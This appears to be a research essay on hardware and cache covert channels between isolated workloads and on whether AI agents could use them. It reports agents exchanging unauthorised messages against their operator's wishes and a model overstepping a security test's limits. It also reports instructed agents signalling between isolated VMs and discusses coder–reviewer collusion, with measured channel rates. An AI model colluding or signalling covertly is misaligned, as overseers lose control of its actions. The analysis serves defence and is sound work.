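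NVIDIA told the team that it doesn't consider this a security issue. It said that the side channel reveals only coarse information and that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The team replied that its method doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. Coarseness is a reasonable defence when the concern is side channels, but it matters less when two programs cooperate, because they can choose a signal that the channel carries well.

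Containers separated the tenants in these tests, and containers on one host use the same GPU driver. VMs can have their own drivers, but NVIDIA doesn't yet support that arrangement on Grace Hopper's type of processor. Even separate VMs wouldn't necessarily prevent leaks, since Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated side channels between VMs on a virtualised NVIDIA GPU, through the small caches that store address translations.

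Earlier studies had found other gaps in MIG. *Veiled Pathways* reported covert and side channels between instances through parts of the GPU outside its compute units. Gu and colleagues cite channels through the bus that connects the GPU to the CPU, and one through an address-translation cache on the A100 generation. NVIDIA says it has fixed the cache channel in the H100 generation. MIG divides the caches and memory that would carry the most data, and channels through the parts that instances still share have so far carried thousands of bits per second rather than millions.

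### Separate GPUs on one server

*Spy in the GPU-box (2022)* demonstrated covert and side channels between linked GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, that method requires a program on one GPU to have access to memory on the other, so an operator can prevent it by forbidding such access. Other researchers have used competition for NVLink itself to infer what GPUs are sending each other. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that this becomes harder as links get faster, because a program has to fill the link to cause a noticeable delay.

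Two GPUs with no direct link can still affect each other through the host's memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller. A program on one GPU timed its own reads from host memory while another GPU wrote to host memory. When both GPUs used the same controller, the typical read time rose by 336 nanoseconds from 845. When they used different controllers, it changed by 0.3 nanoseconds.

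At 20 bit/s, a 512-bit message arrived without errors, and three repeat tests had error rates of 1% to 2%. The error rate was 0.5% in one test at 50 bit/s and about 9% at 100 bit/s. By the capacity formula, doubling the speed from 50 to 100 bit/s raised the rate the channel can carry reliably only from about 48 bit/s to about 56. The channel is thousands of times slower than the one Pessl and colleagues built between two processors through memory modules.

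Song's team also tested whether real model serving produces a detectable signal. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used serving system, with an add-on that keeps intermediate results in host memory. Under four patterns of load, the observing program did no better than chance at detecting activity. The server wrote to host memory in short bursts, and in separate tests they found no signal when average traffic was below about 2 gigabytes per second. This is good evidence that such a server leaks little by accident. It is less informative about a deliberate sender, which could write continuously.

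### Between a processor and a GPU

One party can run on the CPU and the other on the GPU. In *Leaky Buddies*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2020) built what they believed were the first covert channels between the two, on an Intel desktop chip that contains both. One channel used the last-level cache and carried 120 kbit/s with 2% errors. The other used competition for the ring that connects the CPU cores and the GPU to that cache, and carried 400 kbit/s with 0.8% errors. Little else was running on the machine during these tests.

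*MC3* (Dagli, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a covert channel on NVIDIA's Orin chips, which are designed for devices such as robots and vehicles. The CPU and GPU on these chips share main memory but not a last-level cache. The channel carried up to 6.4 kbit/s. The paper gives the error rate at that speed as under 1% in one place and 5% in another, but at 1.3 kbit/s only 0.01% of bits were wrong.

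Most data-centre GPUs have their own memory and sit further from the processor, so neither result applies to them directly. But on machines with separate GPUs, Song and colleagues found that heavy memory use by a program on the processor slowed a GPU's reads from host memory, and that a program on the processor could detect a GPU's writes. They tested only whether activity was detectable and did not measure a transmission rate.

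| Year | Source | Shared part | Setting | Rate | Error rate | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Dutta and colleagues | Last-level cache | Processor and GPU on one desktop chip | 120 kbit/s | 2% | 103 kbit/s |
| 2020 | Dutta and colleagues | Ring connecting cores and GPU to the cache | Same | 400 kbit/s | 0.8% | 373 kbit/s |
| 2024 | Dagli and colleagues | Main memory | Processor and GPU on one Orin chip | 6.4 kbit/s | Under 1% or 5% | – |
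| 2026 | Gu and colleagues | Effects of memory barriers | Two MIG instances, H100 | – | – | 1.57 kbit/s |
| 2026 | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Memory-use counters | Two MIG instances, Grace Hopper | 8.5 kbit/s | 1.5% | – |
| 2026 | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GPU driver | Same; works in about half of runs | 8.1 kbit/s | 4% | – |
| 2026 | Song and colleagues | Host memory controller | Two separate GPUs | 50 bit/s | 0.5% | 48 bit/s |
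| 2026 | Han and Talbot | Read and write circuits | Two processes on one H100, no MIG | 44.0 Mbit/s | Under 1% | Over 40 Mbit/s |

A dash in the capacity column means the published error rate is ambiguous or counts lost and added bits in a way the formula doesn't allow for.

### Timing leaks in model serving

Agents that run no GPU code can still share a model server's KV cache, and an answer starts sooner when the server reuses cached results. *Mirage (2026)* points out that vLLM and SGLang, another common serving system, organise the cache differently but produce the same detectable difference in delay.

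*The Early Bird Catches the Leak (2024)* showed that an observer could use such delays to recover another user's prompt piece by piece. It also found that popular services, including Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI, reused stored results in ways that made timing attacks possible. In a separate audit, Chenchen Gu, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues detected caches shared between users and organisations at seven commercial providers, including OpenAI.

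*CacheSolidarity (2026)* found that the difference in delay that carries the signal disappeared under heavy load, when requests spend most of their time waiting, and was smaller on an H100 than on an A100. *CachePrune (2026)* notes that limiting cache reuse to a single user's session prevents the leak but gives up much of the speed that caching provides. According to a blog post, tianpan.co's *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now reuse results only within one organisation. If so, this protects customers from each other, but two agents that belong to the same customer could still be using the same cache.

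These leaks are side channels because the user whose prompt leaks isn't trying to send anything, although the blog's title uses the word "covert" and NVIDIA's explanation of the problem uses the phrase "covert signal". The studies measure how well an observer can recover text or recognise a reused result, and those measurements can't be converted into a communication rate between two cooperating agents.

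For such a channel to exist, one agent would need some control over what the server stores, and the other would need to see how long the model takes to start answering. An agent normally can't see that delay, because the harness makes the call and passes on only the text. It could if the harness reported timings or if code in the sandbox could call the model directly. Whether two agents could signal through the cache depends on who shares it and how the operator has built the harness.

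Processor caches can also leak a model's text. *I Know What You Said (2025)* used processor cache activity to infer which tokens a locally run model was handling, even when a GPU did most of the computation. This required only an ordinary program running on the same machine's processor.

### Which agents could use a GPU channel

A model doesn't choose the instructions its accelerator runs, and its text mainly affects how much work the accelerator does and how long that takes. The fast GPU channels require one program to deliberately perform particular memory operations and another to time its own operations to within a small fraction of a microsecond. A model can't do either just by generating text.

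An agent's requests leave some trace on the accelerator, since both Gu's and Song's teams could infer the length of a model's answers. But they needed favourable conditions and their own GPU program to observe it. Song's method failed on three of nine fresh runs of the larger models, and it couldn't separate overlapping requests. Batching many users' requests together makes it much harder to link a change in timing to one agent.

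The measured GPU rates therefore apply to agents allowed to run their own GPU programs, as in DeepSeek's GPU sandboxes. If several such sandboxes run at the same time on one GPU without MIG, the closest published measurement is tens of megabits per second. If each sandbox has its own MIG instance, the closest measurement is a few kilobits per second. Neither measurement applies to sandboxes that take turns using the whole GPU, because both experiments ran the two programs simultaneously.

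An agent that can run only processor code can't compete for the memory behind the model's GPUs if its sandbox is on a separate host, as at DeepSeek. An operator who put sandboxes on the spare processor cores of its GPU servers would lose that separation.

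## How often do isolated workloads share a machine?

Every rate in the last two sections applies only when the sender and receiver are on the same physical machine, a condition security researchers call co-residency. Two VMs on different hosts share no cache, memory module or random-number generator, so none of those channels exists between them. How much the measured rates matter therefore depends on how often isolated workloads share a host.

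Agents must share a machine to signal through its hardware, but some channels also require them to use the same processor or memory controller. Figures for how often workloads share a machine are therefore upper limits on how often they share any particular part of it.

### How a scheduler picks a host

When a customer starts a VM, the cloud provider's scheduler chooses the host. The customer can pick a region and a VM type, but providers don't generally publish the rules the scheduler uses to choose among hosts. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual aims. A scheduler may fill machines already in use so that fewer are half empty, or prefer a machine that already holds a copy of the VM's disk image so that the VM starts sooner. It may put one customer's VMs together, or spread them out so that a single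 hardware failure doesn't stop them all.

Function services, also called serverless clouds, leave even more to the provider. The customer supplies code, and the provider starts an instance of it when a request arrives. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical scheduler chooses a host for the instance. It rules out hosts that can't meet the requirements, scores the rest on criteria such as how busy they are, and picks the best. Operators can add affinity rules, which place functions that often exchange data on the same host, or anti-affinity rules, which spread copies of one function over several hosts.

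On Google's function service, Cloud Run, nearly all idle instances were gone after 13 minutes. The scheduler therefore has to place the same code repeatedly, whereas a VM on Amazon's EC2 in 2009 stayed on one machine as long as it ran. An agent's sandbox is more like a function instance, since it starts on demand and often lasts no longer than the task.

### How easily a stranger can land beside a target

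*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009), which measured the first EC2 channels, was mainly about placement. The researchers analysed 1,785 small VMs that they had launched over 18 days, checking whether each shared a machine with any of 1,686 public web servers in the same part of EC2. They found matches for 141 of the servers, or 8.4%. This is a lower bound, because they counted only servers that were still answering requests. When they tried to share a machine with one particular VM that had just started, they succeeded in 12 of 30 trials. Each trial used 20 test VMs at about 10 cents an hour.

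Amazon then changed its network so that the simplest check for co-residency no longer worked. Varadarajan's team tested whether sharing had also become harder to arrange on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure between December 2014 and February 2015. They did at least 190 runs on each, and in every run they started 10 to 30 VMs from each of two accounts, one representing the target and the other the stranger. Providers don't tell customers which VMs share a host, so the team tested each pair by trying to signal through the memory bus.

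They compared the results with purely random placement. If the target has v VMs on separate hosts out of N, and the stranger starts a VMs, the chance that at least one lands beside a target is

1 − (1 − v/N)^a.

The team set N, the number of servers, to 1,000. This overstates the stranger's chance of sharing a machine, since even Amazon's smallest reported data centres had about 50,000 servers. With ten VMs on each side, the formula gives a chance of about 10%. Under the most favourable conditions it found, the team measured a rate of 100% on all three clouds. One run cost between $0.14 and about $8.

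Those rates come from at most nine runs per set-up, and they varied widely with conditions. Some set-ups on EC2 produced no sharing, and smaller regions produced more than large ones. In one of Google's European regions, runs with 30 VMs on each side averaged 10 to 12 sharing pairs, whereas random placement over 1,000 hosts would average 0.9. Either the scheduler was choosing from far fewer hosts than the data centre contained, or it tended to put new VMs on the same hosts.

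The same study briefly tested Heroku, a service that runs customers' web applications in containers, and achieved co-residency in 6 of 10 attempts at no cost. The much larger 2024 study of Cloud Run covered three US data centres, where Zhao's team counted about 200, 470 and 1,700 hosts running the service. They found that each account had a preferred set of hosts, often different from other accounts' sets. The team then used one account as the stranger and two others as targets.

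When the researchers simply started 4,800 instances from the stranger's account, none shared a host with the target's instances in four of the six combinations of target and data centre. In the other two, the accounts' preferred hosts happened to overlap, and the stranger's instances shared hosts with 81% and 100% of the target's. After the researchers adapted their launches to Google's placement rules, the figure was between 61% and 100% in all six combinations, at an estimated cost of $23 to $27 per data centre. It was still between 41% and 97% when both sides ran in lightweight VMs instead of containers. VMs strengthen the isolation between workloads on a host but have little effect on which workloads are placed there.

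*Bit of a Close Talker* (Shao, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Azure Functions, Microsoft's function service, using one target account and one stranger's account. The stranger's functions ran on 230 machines on average and shared a machine with the target in all five trials. A true success rate of 75% would still produce five successes in a row about a quarter of the time. But all the experiments together cost less than $25, so the stranger could easily have afforded to try again after one or two failures.

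These success rates apply when someone is trying to share a machine with another customer. For two customers who aren't trying to, the best evidence is the first Cloud Run experiment, in which most combinations had no overlap and a few had a lot. All of these studies concern ordinary processors, and none measured how often different tenants' GPU jobs share a server, though Song and colleagues write that schedulers pack unrelated jobs into one chassis.

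### How the providers responded

Google classified the Cloud Run findings as an abuse risk and gave them to its Trust & Safety team. Microsoft did not consider the Azure Functions result a vulnerability and said it already had defences against side channels. Shao's team replied that those defences are separate from the scheduler. Both positions are reasonable. Sharing a machine harms nobody by itself, but Microsoft's answer holds only if its other defences cover every shared part of the hardware.

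Cloud providers remain sceptical that attackers can get onto the same machine as a chosen target and then pick out a signal from the noise, according to *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025). They had some reason for doubt, because researchers had mostly demonstrated such attacks on their own quiet machines, as *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges. The 2025 article answers the objection by demonstrating a leak from one tenant to another on Cloud Run.

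### Double-Dip, a scheduler that groups each tenant's work

A stranger can't predict random placement, but randomness only sets how many attempts they need, because the chance of success in the formula above approaches 100% as a grows. Shao's team found the same in simulation and concluded that full randomness is unsafe.

They proposed a scheduler called Double-Dip, designed to keep the number of different tenants on each host low. When a tenant's function needs a host, Double-Dip first looks for one with enough room where that tenant is already active. If there is none, it picks the host with the fewest different tenants among those with enough room.

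The team simulated 100 hosts, each with room for up to 1,024 functions, and compared Double-Dip with a scheduler modelled on Cloud Run's. With five hostile accounts making ten attempts each, the attackers reached the target in 5.6% of runs under Double-Dip and 49.5% under the other scheduler. With 50 hostile accounts, the figures were 30.6% and 100%. Each figure is an average over 1,000 runs, so chance explains little of the difference. But a simulation leaves out most of what a provider's real scheduler has to handle.

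The performance loss was small. In the largest test on a real 50-machine cluster, the share of requests that avoided a slow start differed by 0.39% between the two schedulers. Double-Dip doesn't guarantee separation as renting whole hosts would, but for the team's example workload, renting whole hosts cost more than ten times as much.

In a later simulation with 512 hosts and about 200 tenants, *Kumo* (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026) found no sharing between attacker and target under Double-Dip, but some under each of three other schedulers. This is weaker evidence for Double-Dip than it seems, because there were more than two hosts for every tenant, which left plenty of room for a scheduler that avoids mixing tenants to succeed. *Kumo* also describes Double-Dip as avoiding hosts that recently ran the same tenant's work, the reverse of the original rule, so it may have tested a different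 rule.

*Secure Resource Management in Cloud Computing*, a survey by Saxena, Swain and colleagues (2025), describes an earlier scheme based on the same idea as Double-Dip. The scheme, called Previously-Selected-Servers-First, sends a customer's new VMs to servers that have hosted that customer before. Another scheme bases each placement on which customers have already shared a server. All of these policies limit how many different customers each customer shares a server with.

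### When all the agents belong to one tenant

Cloud security researchers study whether an attacker can get onto the same machine as a victim who is a different tenant. But a developer that runs thousands of its own agents is a single tenant to the cloud provider, however carefully the developer isolates the agents from each other. The provider's guarantees between tenants therefore don't require it to keep those agents apart. The scheduler may place them on the same machine during normal operation, so nobody has to pay for repeated attempts to bring them together.

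A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a scheduler places each agent at random on one of N equal hosts, independently of the others. Wherever the first agent of a pair goes, the second joins it with probability 1/N. Among k agents there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that share a host is

k(k − 1)/2N.

If 100 agents are placed at random on 1,000 hosts, the expected number of pairs sharing a host is 4,950/1,000, or about 5. The chance that at least one pair shares a host is over 99%, even though there are ten hosts for every agent. Each agent has about a 9% chance of sharing a host with at least one of the other 99.

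The number of agent pairs that share a host grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. With 1,000 agents on the same 1,000 hosts, the expected number of such pairs is about 500. Doubling the number of hosts only halves that number.

The chance that agents share a host depends on how many pairs, tasks and sandboxes are involved. If one agent writes code and another reviews it, the chance that they share a host is 1 in 1,000. A developer who runs 1,000 such pairs at once should expect about one pair to share a host. If every new task gets fresh random hosts, a single pair is more likely than not to share a host at least once in 700 tasks. By the formula that Varadarajan's team used, two agents with ten sandboxes each would share at least one host about 10% of the time, if each agent's sandboxes are all on different hosts.

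Real schedulers don't place work at random, and their choices can greatly change how often a single tenant's agents share a machine. The next table compares several placements of the same 100 agents.

| Placement of 100 agents | Pairs that share a host |
|---|---|
| Every agent on a different host | 0 |
| At random over 1,000 hosts | About 5 |
| At random over 160 hosts | About 31 |
| Ten agents on each of ten hosts | 450 |
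| All on one host | 4,950 |

The third row uses roughly the number of host machines in one unit of DeepSeek's sandbox system.

In measurements on public clouds, the rate at which one account's VMs shared a machine varied by provider. In 2009, Ristenpart's team never saw two VMs from one EC2 account on the same machine. Varadarajan's team found the same on EC2 in 2015, except in two unusual runs at the end of January, when three VMs from one account shared a host. The team suspected an internal incident at Amazon. Amazon had been spreading each tenant's VMs across machines, presumably for reliability, but it had not promised this separation, which could lapse without notice. On Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the team saw many VMs from the same account sharing hosts.

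Function services pack workloads more tightly. When Zhao's team started 800 instances of one service on Cloud Run, Google put them on 75 hosts, with 10 or 11 on most hosts. A typical instance therefore shared its host with nine or ten others from the same tenant. Random placement across the 474 hosts the team found in that data centre would have given it an average of 1.7. Different services from the same account also went to mostly the same hosts, so splitting agents between services would not have separated them. Shao's team found that Azure Functions put functions from the same application on the same machines and separate applications on different ones.

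Affinity rules could make this worse for the agents that a developer most wants to keep independent. For example, a coding agent and its reviewer work on the same files and exchange a lot of data, and a scheduler with affinity rules tries to put such workloads on one host.

Double-Dip has the same drawback. If one tenant starts 100 agents and the first host has room for all of them, the rule puts all 100 there (the last row of the table). Ristenpart's team recommended that providers let customers pay for machines reserved for their own VMs, which also keeps other tenants out by grouping one tenant's work together. These defences are sensible for a tenant that trusts all of its own programs. A developer that doesn't fully trust its own agents would need the opposite rule, one that puts agents on separate machines, at least when they are supposed to be independent.

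A developer with its own sandbox hosts can set that rule, because its scheduler decides where each sandbox runs and can keep a record. A developer that rents function instances can't directly control or record placement, because the provider chooses the hosts and doesn't disclose them. It could put the two groups of agents under separate accounts, which often had different preferred hosts on Cloud Run. This would make sharing less likely but wouldn't rule it out, since the overlaps of 81% and 100% in the 2024 study were between separate accounts.

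## Would AI agents use such a channel, and how many bits would matter?

In the experiments on processors and GPUs, researchers wrote the sender and receiver solely to signal. For AI agents, we need separate evidence on whether they can signal this way, whether they would do so without instructions, and whether the messages would do harm. An agent may be able to signal but never do it, and two agents that do signal may have nothing important to pass on.

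### What agents have done under instruction

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that agents the company had told to test its research environment passed test data between isolated VMs through shared hardware. So at least some models are able to use such a channel.

How much this evidence shows depends on how much help the agents had. According to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, exchanging the data was the agents' assigned task. In most of the tests, the researchers also pointed the agents to a particular channel or gave them a scheme for encoding the data. In one other test, the agents got only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest. Implementing a known design is a programming task, which current agents do well. Choosing a design and agreeing on a code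 is harder, and fewer tests show that agents can do it.

机器之心 adds that most of the channels were slow and hard to exploit. The models were also among the strongest available. OpenAI's wider testing effort, which used hundreds of billions of tokens, included a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal research model. Weaker models might fail at the same task today, but I don't expect operators to be able to rely on that for long.

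Instructing agents to do something is a sensible way to test whether they can. If the agents had tried hard and failed, even with hints, they probably would not have succeeded unprompted, so the result would have been reassuring about inclination too. Their success leaves open what they would have done if the researchers hadn't asked. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* makes the same qualification, reporting that the agents got around the barriers "when asked".

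For some threats, it matters only whether an agent is able to signal. Tom's Hardware points out that a hijacked agent on a shared cloud server could in theory exchange data with another program on the same machine without network monitoring detecting it. The hijacker supplies the motive, so the agent's own inclinations hardly matter. The same is true when a customer tells an agent to signal. An operator who mainly fears outsiders can therefore rely on the October result almost as it stands, but one who wants to know whether its own agents would start signalling to each other needs different evidence.

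### What agents do without instructions

The most relevant evidence comes from an incident involving ordinary software, not shared hardware. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission in the summer of 2026, and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the models' actions as unintended and their communication as unexpected.

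This is strong evidence that some agents will communicate against the operator's wishes when it helps them with a task, but much weaker evidence that they would do so through a processor. Ordinary software carries readable text, so an agent that comes across other agents' messages can understand them and reply. A signal in shared hardware looks like occasional small slowdowns, which an agent can't interpret unless it already knows the code.

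The models and the setting were also unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and an internal research model carried out much of the activity. OpenAI notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Models that customers use may be less inclined to behave this way, but the incident doesn't show how much less.

An agent can have a reason to communicate secretly without being hostile to its operator. If agents score better when they share information, but the operator penalises any sharing it notices, then secret sharing scores highest, followed by working alone and then open sharing. Training that rewards only the score would favour secret sharing if the agents ever came across it.

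AI agents would probably find easier routes first. Signalling through hardware is slower and more laborious than leaving a file somewhere, so an agent that wants to communicate has little reason to try it while a simpler route exists. Hardware becomes more attractive as operators close the simpler routes. The absence of hardware signalling in past incidents is therefore weak evidence that agents wouldn't use it on a system where the other routes really are closed.

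Asking a model what it would do doesn't settle the question either. 机器之心 describes experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute on an Anthropic model that had overstepped the limits of a security test. When the researchers had the model continue the task in simulation, it nearly always overstepped again, even after they made it clearer that the people affected were real and had nothing to do with the test. In separate runs, they asked the model about the behaviour, and the more clearly they described it, the more often the model acknowledged that it was out of bounds. The institute cautions against applying the results to all deployments. Newer models overstepped less often in replays, but they may have recognised that they were being tested.

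A better experiment would give pairs of isolated agents a task they could do better by sharing information, without mentioning communication. Only some pairs would share a host. If information known to just one agent appeared in the other's work only when they shared a host, the shared hardware would be the most likely channel.

A test that finds no signalling can't rule out rare cases. If a pair of agents signals with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no signalling in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So 300 runs without signalling would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such runs. That number is not unrealistic for a system like DeepSeek's, which can run more than 300,000 sandboxes at once.

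### Collusion, and copies that act alike

Agents collude when they coordinate without their operator's permission and against what the operator wants. They can do this through a covert channel, but they can also do it in plain text, as they did in the incident METR investigated. The agents in OpenAI's October test weren't colluding in this sense, because the operator had asked for the exchange.

Two copies of one model can appear to collude without communicating. Suppose a coding agent takes a shortcut and its reviewer, a copy of the same model, approves it. The reviewer may have received a signal, or it may just have the same blind spot or the same view of which shortcuts are acceptable. Putting the two on separate hosts would stop a signal through shared hardware but wouldn't change the reviewer's judgement.

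An operator can tell these cases apart by changing a secret that only the first agent knows, while keeping everything the second agent is allowed to see the same. If the second agent's behaviour changes systematically with the secret, information is reaching it by some route. If it doesn't, their similar behaviour probably comes from shared training and instructions. One such comparison proves little, because agents vary from run to run.

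A real channel is also more useful to similar agents, because they need fewer bits. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. A coding agent could therefore tell its reviewer which one of 1,000 changes to let through with about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This works only if the reviewer can already interpret the number and will cooperate. Two copies of one model, working from similar instructions, are more likely to meet those conditions than two unrelated models.

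### What a hardware channel requires

Even two willing agents can't signal through hardware unless several other conditions hold. Each gives the operator a place to intervene.

| The agents need | The operator can |
|---|---|
| Co-residency, and a hardware part in common | Put agents that should be independent on separate hosts |
| Permission to run code | Offer a fixed set of tools in place of arbitrary programs |
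| A precise clock | Make the sandbox's clocks coarser |
| A shared convention for what the signals mean | Limit earlier contact between the agents, or use different models |
| A reason to communicate | Reward each agent for work that the other can't improve by sharing |

Removing any one of these is enough in principle, but some are hard to remove without making the agent less useful. A coding agent that can't run code can't test what it writes, and one that has to speed up a program needs a fairly precise clock.

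The need for a convention separates AI agents from the programs in the earlier experiments. Gligor observes that an analyst can't predict how a sender and receiver will coordinate their timing, because they agree on it privately. He therefore recommends assuming that coordination takes no time. That is fair when one person writes both programs. Two agents that have never been in contact would have to get their convention from an earlier permitted conversation, a note in a shared file, somebody's instructions, or some other source. In most of OpenAI's tests, the researchers supplied part of the convention.

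I would still not rely on this as a barrier. Copies of one model might independently choose the same convention, since they were trained on the same material and tend to make the same choices. The test with the broad list of weaknesses also shows that agents can devise an encoding themselves when they have reason to.

The operator has the least control over the last requirement, because it can change the rewards but can't directly check what an agent is trying to do. The requirements also aren't independent, since an agent with a strong reason to communicate will look for ways to meet the others, so it would be a mistake to guess a probability for each row and multiply them.

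### The official thresholds

Since removing every channel is rarely practical, operators need some idea of how much leakage they can accept. The best-known numbers come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers. It gives three levels:

- Above 100 bit/s, a channel's capacity counts as high, and systems that hold classified or sensitive information at several levels should not contain such a channel.
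- Below 1 bit/s, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 0.1 bit/s, the system should, wherever possible, be able to audit the channel's use, so that administrators can detect and correct a significant leak.

The upper figure was based on the computer terminals of the time, many of which ran at about 100 bit/s. According to the guideline, a system shouldn't be called secure if it leaks data as fast as a common device normally produces output. The 1 bit/s figure was a compromise, because slow channels were deeply built into system designs and removing them would have slowed the computer for legitimate users.

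Neither reason has much to do with the harm a given number of bits can do. A leaked password is no less harmful now that terminals are far faster than they were in 1985.

Under Gligor's guide to applying the criteria, developers have to rate each channel under ideal conditions, with no noise and no other programs running. This makes the thresholds stricter, because a channel rated at 1 bit/s would carry less on a busy machine. The thresholds are looser for combined channels, because the criteria don't require developers to consider several channels together. Ten channels of 0.9 bit/s would each be acceptable, but two programs using all ten in parallel could send 9 bit/s. Gligor recommends considering such combinations when analysing the threats to a particular installation.

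Most channels that researchers have measured between VMs exceed 1 bit/s. The 2017 cache channel on EC2 reached 362 kbit/s, more than 3,600 times the guideline's threshold for a high rate.

### How long a message takes

The time needed to send a message is its length in bits divided by the rate at which the channel reliably carries information. The next table applies this to the guideline's three levels and to 5,000 bit/s, a rate that appears in recent work on data centres. The page of text has 1,000 characters at 8 bits each. The model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights) at 8 bits each, or 560 billion bits in total.

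| Message | 0.1 bit/s | 1 bit/s | 100 bit/s | 5,000 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.01 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| 256-bit encryption key | 43 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 2.6 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| Page of 8,000 bits | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 177,000 years | 17,700 years | 177 years | 3.5 years |

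The weights are about two billion times as long as the key, so no single rate is a sensible limit for both. At the "acceptable" level of 1 bit/s, a channel would take more than 10,000 years to carry the weights but only about four minutes to carry an encryption key. Even at 0.1 bit/s, it could carry 720 bits during a two-hour task, which is almost three keys or 72 of the 10-bit messages in the reviewer example.

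Some of the measured rates are also high enough to send the weights. This would take about 18 days at 362 kbit/s, or about three and a half hours at the 44 Mbit/s that Han and Talbot measured between two programs on one GPU. In both cases, the weights would only reach another program on the same machine and would still have to leave it.

### Why capacity is a poor guide for short messages

Moskowitz and Kang, two researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, saw this problem in the 1990s. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that capacity alone can't show whether a system is secure, because capacity describes what happens over a very long transmission. Their example is a channel without any noise that gets slower each time it is used. The first bit takes one unit of time, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average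 rate is

n/(2ⁿ − 1),

which approaches zero as n grows. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, and yet four bits get through perfectly in 15 units. If one unit is a millisecond, ten bits take about a second and 20 bits take about 17 minutes, but 40 bits take 35 years. Anyone who looked only at the capacity would conclude that nothing could get through.

They also mention a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly and then nothing but noise, which also has zero capacity. Gligor calls channels that stop working after a fixed amount of data "transient" and warns against ignoring them if that amount is large. Even a small amount is enough for a key or a 10-bit message. On a crowded host, two agents might share a part of the processor only briefly before the scheduler moves one of them, but that may be long enough to send such a message.

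Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which states how many bits may leak, within what time, and how accurately. Accuracy matters because a page with a few wrong letters is still readable, but a cryptographic key with one wrong bit won't work until that bit is corrected.

A limit on total bits is more natural for agents than a limit on rate, because an agent's task has a beginning and an end. If an operator decides that no more than 10 bits may pass between a coding agent and its reviewer during a two-hour task, the average rate cannot exceed 10/7,200, or about 0.0014 bit/s. That is about 70 times stricter than the lowest threshold of 1985. The right limit depends on what the agents could do with the bits. For a reviewer whose whole output is "approve" or "reject", even one bit could be too many.

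### The case for tolerating kilobits per second

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives a much looser limit. It is a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The survey covers how countries could check that a data centre keeps to an international agreement on AI, for example that it runs only approved models. The data centre's owner is called the prover. The other party, the verifier, sends inspectors and installs devices that monitor the network cables. Monitoring the cables is useless if data can bypass them, for instance by radio, sound, power lines or cooling water.

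The survey argues that the verifier should accept a few kilobits per second of possible leakage instead of trying to stop it all. Part of the argument is physical. The capacity of a channel with a frequency band of width B is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. To keep a band one gigahertz wide below 1 kbit/s, the verifier has to push the signal down to less than a millionth of the noise. When the signal is that weak, capacity is almost proportional to S/N, so cutting the leak to 1 bit/s would require the signal to be another thousand times weaker. Metal enclosures, filters and deliberate noise can all help, but each further reduction costs more.

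The rest of the argument is that a few kilobits per second are of little use to the prover. At 5,000 bit/s, moving the 70-billion-parameter model in or out takes over three years (last row of the table). MIRI also considers such rates useless for the usual way of training one model across many machines, because the machines must constantly exchange large updates, and nearly useless for secretly running a model across several machines. It estimates that the equipment for eight server racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. These are early estimates from a three-week project, and the survey recommends building a prototype and trying to defeat it before anyone relies on the design.

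I find the limit reasonable for the theft of large models, but theft could take much less than three years. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, would take 65 days. Using several channels at once would also shorten the time, as Gligor warned. The survey's target is around kilobits per second for each rack or group of racks, and 100 groups that each leaked a different part of a large model would need only 13 days. The signals would still have to get past the outer perimeter that MIRI proposes around the whole building, so the limit there has to apply to the total from all groups as well as to each one.

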